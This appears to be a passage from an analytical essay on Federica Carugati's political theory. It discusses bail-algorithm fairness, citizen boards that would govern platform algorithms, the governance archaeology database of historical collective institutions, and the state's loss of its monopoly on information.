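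The court could demand stronger evidence before labelling anyone in group A as high risk. Suppose this cut the number wrongly jailed in that group from 100 to 25, matching group B's rate of 5 per cent, and the number rightly jailed from 400 to 250. Then 75 more people who would attend their trials stay free, and so do 150 more who miss theirs. The court would also treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

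An auditor can measure all this, but cannot say whether the change is worth making. That depends on how much a wrongful month in jail matters compared with a victim's wait for a trial, and a statistician has no special authority to decide that. A council of citizens could weigh the two, and also ask whether the court would do better to send reminders and pay bus fares than to predict who will miss court. Carugati and Levi probably knew this idea, since *A Moral Political Economy* (2021) lists in its references "Interventions over Predictions", a paper on risk assessment by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues.

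The council would still need the auditor to check the table. It might also leave out the people with the most to lose. If one adult in a hundred has been in jail awaiting trial, a random council of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. Organisers could reserve seats, but somebody would have to decide which groups deserve them.

### Aytac's citizen boards

Aytac's later, much more detailed proposal would give each of the biggest social networks and search engines a "citizen board of governance" with power over the algorithms that rank and recommend content. A lottery balanced to reflect the population and the platform's users would pick each board's 51 members. They would serve for three years with substantial pay, and a third of them would be replaced every year.

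A board could veto a new algorithm, freeze one already in use, or commission a replacement and require the company to cooperate. It would have to justify its decisions at public hearings. Courts could check that a decision concerned democratic communication and complied with the laws on free speech and discrimination, but could not overrule it just because they thought it unwise.

Aytac doesn't want elected politicians to control what voters see on the platforms, because they could use that power to protect themselves. He compares this to a defendant picking the jury. Breaking up the companies would split the large shared audience that makes the platforms useful for public debate, and letting users buy their own algorithms might fragment it further. A lottery gives the power to people who don't owe their seats to a company or a party and cannot stand for re-election.

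Fifty-one people is a small sample, however. If 40 per cent of the public supported a policy, a purely random board would start with a majority for it about 7 per cent of the time. Aytac concedes that the number is far from ideal, but argues that the boards of the five main companies would together represent the public better. This helps less than it seems, because each board decides for its own company.

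Critics may also doubt that ordinary people could govern technology they don't understand. Aytac replies that board members would say what they want an algorithm to do, hire experts to build it and check the observable results, such as whether its errors fall equally on different groups. When experts disagree, the board could have them debate and judge whose reasoning is sounder. Some algorithms are too opaque to explain, but company directors and regulators have the same problem, and the board could refuse to allow such algorithms.

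The bail example partly supports him. A patient reader can follow the table without training, and the hard part is choosing between values. But somebody had to decide which rows to include, and a table with only the 80 per cent figures would have made the algorithm look fair. Opposing experts are a good remedy for this if each side has access to the data, but they help less when the side with the weaker case argues more persuasively.

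Capture is another worry. Lobbyists would find it hard to rig the lottery, but they could approach members afterwards, and a member might hope for a job at the company when the term ends. The ten expert advisers on each board are probably a bigger risk. They would train the members, supervise the lottery and recommend speakers for hearings, and each of the country's ten biggest parties would appoint one. Aytac wants a mixture of views so that no party dominates, but this gives parties influence over a body he designed to be independent of them. In a country with two large parties, most of the advisers would also come from very small ones. His safeguards include letting new members learn from older ones instead of relying on the advisers, and letting campaign groups send their own speakers to hearings if they collect enough signatures.

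The boards' legal authority can also be challenged, because on one view of corporate law a company exists only to make money for its shareholders, and a citizen board would interfere with that. Aytac answers that legal scholars disagree about this view, and that companies with so much influence over public debate could have their own legal category. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving randomly selected panels any power to make policy, because voters cannot remove them. Aytac replies that his boards would take power from company executives, who are not elected either. This reply is convincing when a board vetoes a company's algorithm, but less so when the board commissions a new one, partly with public money, because it is then making public policy.

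A company could avoid the legal problem by setting up a panel voluntarily. Seger and colleagues report that Meta ran several national and transnational pilots, followed by a near-global process, and that Twitter planned a pilot before it was sold. But a company can ignore or abolish a panel it created, which is a good reason to want binding powers. Binding powers would require new laws, and the politicians whom Aytac doesn't trust with the algorithms would have to pass them. In Carugati and Levi's theory of change, new ideas come first but need a popular movement and a political leader willing to take them up, which suggests that passing such laws would be hard.

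## Historical governance records and the digital state

Since 2021, Carugati and Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado, have been collecting past practices of collective government. They call this governance archaeology and hope the collection will help people design new institutions.

### Building the database

Carugati and Schneider (2023) explain in *Governance Archaeology*, an essay in *Daedalus*, that the project grew out of a problem in software design. Both took part in the Metagovernance Project, a group of researchers and practitioners who design tools for governing online communities. One tool, CommunityRule, helps groups write and publish their own basic rules. The mutual-aid groups and open-source developers who used it needed more options than standard bylaws offered, so Carugati and Schneider looked for more in history.

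They started with two collections that describe societies around the world, the Ethnographic Atlas and the Human Relations Area Files, and selected communities with some form of collective governance, meaning that members share power, take part in decisions or enforce the rules themselves. The wider society need not be democratic, so a village council inside an empire qualifies.

MEDLab's *Database* (2024), a guide from Schneider's research group, defines an institution as a structure through which people make legislative or judicial decisions. An institution is collective if more than one person gathers there to decide on the community's behalf. This definition of an institution is narrower than the usual one in Carugati's field and would exclude, for instance, the Athenian habit of lending to neighbours without interest. A mechanism is a specific practice or rule, which the team classes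 under access, decision-making or enforcement.

The table shows how someone might enter the Athenian courts under this scheme.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Community | Athens |
| Geography | Southern Europe |
| Time span, by century | −6 to −4 |
| Size | 100,001–1,000,000 |
| Institution | Popular court |
| Access mechanism | A lottery assigns jurors to panels |
| Decision-making mechanism | Jurors vote by secret ballot |
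| Enforcement mechanism | The winner of a private suit collects the money himself |

Even this simple case involves awkward choices. Athens would fall into the next size bracket down if the team counted only citizens rather than all inhabitants, so any finding about community size depends on whom the team counts as members. Recording dates by century also hides the city's brief oligarchies.

In May 2024, MEDLab reported 67 communities, over 300 institutions and about 100 mechanisms, and no newer count seems to exist. The *Daedalus* essay listed the same number of mechanisms but more communities (over 100) and institutions (about 450). MEDLab doesn't explain the drop. Both counts average roughly four and a half institutions per community, so the team probably removed whole communities, perhaps after tightening its criteria. Those communities seem to have added few mechanisms that the others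 lacked.

### Patterns in the cases

Carugati and Schneider found collective governance in communities of many sizes, with large assemblies almost as common as small councils. They also found that similar practices could work very differently. Among Tshiluba speakers in Central Africa, a council of peers elected a chief for a short term, and the winner had to pay them a substantial sum. The Wyandot of North America also elected chiefs, but to hereditary positions, and other chiefs, elders and a village council limited their power. A search of the database for elected chiefs alone would miss most of these differences.

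The authors think these cases count against theories that treat selfishness, ignorance and apathy as fundamental obstacles to self-government. The cases show that people have governed themselves collectively in many settings, but not how often such attempts fail, because the team looked only for communities that had collective governance. To learn what makes collective governance likely, researchers would also need to study similar communities without it. The published fields don't record how well an institution worked, though the dates give a rough idea of how long a community lasted.

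This limits what researchers can learn from the database about modern experiments, such as citizen assemblies and the user-controlled social network Mastodon. In the conference abstract *Governance Archaeology*, Carugati (2023) admits that some of these experiments succeed and others fail, and that we don't know why.

Separate research supports the finding about size. In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) used archaeological and written evidence to compare 40 cases from 31 polities, and found that neither population nor region was closely related to collective rule. In an October 2024 talk in Hamburg, also called *Governance Archaeology*, Carugati reported that the mechanisms of collective governance vary by region and community size. The two results are compatible because large and small communities can both govern collectively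 using different rules.

Carugati and Schneider also warn against assuming that collective government is good government. In the Kuba Kingdom of Central Africa, people governed collectively only within their villages, while nobles and kings ruled above that level. An assembly may also have had little real power, and it is hard to tell from the surviving evidence whether it did.

### A guild's punishment for cheats

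Tank (2023), who worked on the database, gives a practical example in *On Governance Archeology*. Merchant guilds dealt in valuable goods when it was hard to get redress through the courts. They expelled cheats and hung their portraits in the guild hall, where their peers abused them and refused them entry. Tank suggests that Raid Guild, an online community of blockchain developers, could similarly display images of expelled members on its home page.

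Whether this would work depends on how easily a cheat can come back. Taking on a new identity is easier online than it was for a merchant, whom others could recognise by sight. Suppose a member earns £200 a month through an online community and could steal £1,500 from a client. If expulsion is permanent, the thief is worse off after eight months. But if the thief can open a new account and rebuild a reputation in three months, expulsion costs only £600 and the theft pays.

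A designer could make up the difference with a deposit. If each new account required £1,000, which the community kept when it expelled someone for cheating, the thief would lose £1,600 in total and the theft would no longer be profitable. The deposit would also keep out honest people who couldn't afford it. Checking members' identities would avoid that problem but would reduce their privacy.

The portraits also had a limited audience, mostly people who might have traded with the cheat. Anyone can see a notice on a home page, and copies may survive long after the community has forgiven the member or discovered that it expelled the wrong person. A designer could apply the guild's reasoning about reputation more safely by showing the notice only to members, allowing an appeal and removing it after a fixed time.

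### Non-Western cases and "ancestry"

Carugati and Schneider deliberately looked for cases outside the West, even though Western ones are often better documented. Their empirical reason is that Western democracy is a tiny part of human experience with self-government, and anyone who studies only that part may mistake local habits for general rules. They also want, for moral reasons, a world with room for many ways of life, and think its designers should draw on more than one tradition.

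This kind of borrowing has an ugly history. Benjamin Franklin held up the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, a union of Native American nations, as an example to embarrass his fellow colonists into organising at least as well, but called its members "Ignorant Savages". Scholars dispute how much the Confederacy influenced American institutions. Amelia Winger-Bearskin, an artist from the Seneca-Cayuga Nation, pointed out to Carugati and Schneider that the colonists adapted the idea of a confederation but left out the power that passed through the female line.

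The authors respond to this history with the idea of "ancestry". They ask people who borrow a practice to treat its creators as political ancestors, to whom they owe something even without a blood tie. A designer should say where an idea came from and, where possible, work with living descendants, who should have a say in how researchers use the data. Reparations may also be due. Borrowers need not admire these ancestors, and the authors expect them to reject parts of what they inherit. The authors are still working out what ancestry means for communities of the distant past, whose members cannot give permission, so the duties are clearest where descendants can speak for themselves.

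Carugati and Schneider credit the idea to the artists in *Excavations*, a six-month residency that led to an online exhibition at the 2021 United Nations Internet Governance Forum in Poland. They curated it with Darija Medic. The artists tagged their works with mechanisms from the database, though the links to history were often loose. Winger-Bearskin proposed a chatbot about Indigenous land and sky. Mateus Guzzo drew on Cybersyn, a computer system planned under Chile's socialist president Salvador Allende, to imagine a simulation of Brazilian public debate. According to MEDLab's *Meet the Excavations Cohort*, Mara Karayanni set out to replace male pronouns in software documentation with female and neutral ones. The exhibition most clearly affected the project itself, leading Carugati and Schneider to think about their obligations to the people they studied.

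### Moving a practice to a new setting

Even if a designer borrows a practice respectfully, it may fail in its new setting. Tank accepts, for example, that a virtual community cannot reproduce alliances through marriage. In her 2020 essay, Carugati raised the same problem about Athens, which was smaller and usually more homogeneous than a modern state and did not recognise universal rights.

Carugati and Schneider reply that they want to widen the range of options and let each community judge what suits it, not offer ideal institutions to copy. They add that thinking of past people as ancestors makes it harder to ignore the norms and culture that made their institutions work, and that a database cannot replace detailed study of a case.

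This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves the hardest work to users, who may know very little about the original setting. The early database listed about thirty cultural values, such as solidarity and ritual. Tank (2022), in *Governance Archaeology*, also described adding tags for social, economic and ethnic divisions and for imbalances of power. The fields that MEDLab documented in 2024 include neither the values nor these tags, though a designer would need both to judge whether a practice might transfer.

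In her 2020 essay, Carugati also suggests using online communities as a testing ground, since they can try a rule for a month and drop it if it fails. But as she notes, leaving is easier online. A rule may succeed there because unhappy members have left, and leaving a country is much harder.

### From archaeology to ecologies

By May 2025, Carugati and Schneider's teams were expanding the project to include living communities, under the name Governance Ecologies. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *From Governance Archaeology to Governance Ecologies*, the organisers acknowledge that the earlier research under-represented the Global South, despite its effort to look beyond the West. Carugati leads the King's team that catalogues most of the historical cases. MEDLab mainly covers contemporary ones, including Indigenous communities, firms governed by their members and online groups.

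The organisers were looking for partners in South America and hoped to add Africa and Asia later. Living communities can explain what a rule means to them and correct a bad entry, which makes the duties of ancestry easier to carry out. They may also want to keep some practices private, which a public database would have to respect.

### Information and the digital state

In 2023 Carugati and two scholars of international affairs, Cyanne Loyle and Jessica Steinberg, also wrote an essay for the magazine *Noema* about what governments need to know. *The Sensitive Politics Of Information For Digital States* argues that digital technology has ended the state's monopoly on information.

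A state needs information to coerce, tax and administer. The police need to know who is planning an attack, and a welfare office needs to know who qualifies for help. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate violence. Carugati and colleagues argue that the modern state also monopolised the information it needed, which it gathered through its own bureaucracies, police forces and armies. Companies now hold much of that information and tend to have better tools than the state for analysing it.

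Governments can build their own tools, but these tend to lag behind commercial ones and raise their own ethical concerns. Relying on companies can reduce public trust in government. In 2020, the news outlet *Vice* revealed that the American military had a contract with Babel Street. The company's product Locate X collects location data from phone apps, including a Muslim dating app whose users probably don't expect the military to see their location.

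A dispute over an iPhone shows how these choices work in practice. In 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik attacked a social services centre in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted to search Farook's phone, which could erase its data after too many wrong passcodes, and asked Apple for software to get round this protection. Apple refused, citing privacy. The government went to court but dropped the case after an Australian firm, Azimuth Security, got into the phone.

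To open the phone without outside help, the FBI would have needed specialists who could keep up with each new model. Forcing Apple to help might have been quicker, but the same method could have threatened other customers' privacy. The FBI succeeded by paying Azimuth, but only after Apple had publicly refused the government. Because the FBI got the information, it lost mainly time, money and some authority. Carugati and colleagues say that it was perhaps embarrassed, but that the state's survival was not at stake.

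Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak had to rely on private service providers when he shut down the internet to stop protesters from organising. A company's power to refuse can protect citizens from such a government, so a weaker state is not always a worse result. The authors recognise that a state with unchecked access to information can repress people more easily.

In taxation, digital technology seems to have helped governments follow ordinary transactions while making some large fortunes harder to trace. Ethiopia began digitising its tax system in 2010, and the authors report a 12 per cent rise in income tax revenue and a 48 per cent rise in value-added tax revenue. But people can now move and hide assets across borders more easily, and the authors cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that states lose $500–600 billion a year to tax evasion.

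Results in administration are also mixed. Estonians can vote from home and use digital IDs for public services, but the country is small and started early. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions, vulnerable people lost access to vital services without being able to see why. Indiana failed to use information fairly, and a government with a complete monopoly on information could fail in the same way.

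States probably never had such a monopoly. By the authors' own account, Athens relied on private citizens instead of police or a central bureaucracy. Even if the authors mean only modern states, those governments also relied on others long before the internet. Employers reported wages, banks kept account records and telephone companies knew who had called whom. Much of what people now keep on a phone would once have gone unrecorded, so the FBI had not simply lost access to information it used to have.

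A safer claim is that governments were once better placed than anyone else to gather and analyse information about a whole population, and that some companies now do it better. The choice between building tools and relying on companies would be just as difficult. The Athenian example also suggests what a state should expect of the private parties it relies on. An Athenian who accused someone had to make his case before a jury of fellow citizens, but a firm that sells location data to an army may never have to explain itself to the people it tracks.

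The essay mentions AI only in passing, and Carugati does not seem to have published or spoken publicly on the subject from 2024 to 2026.
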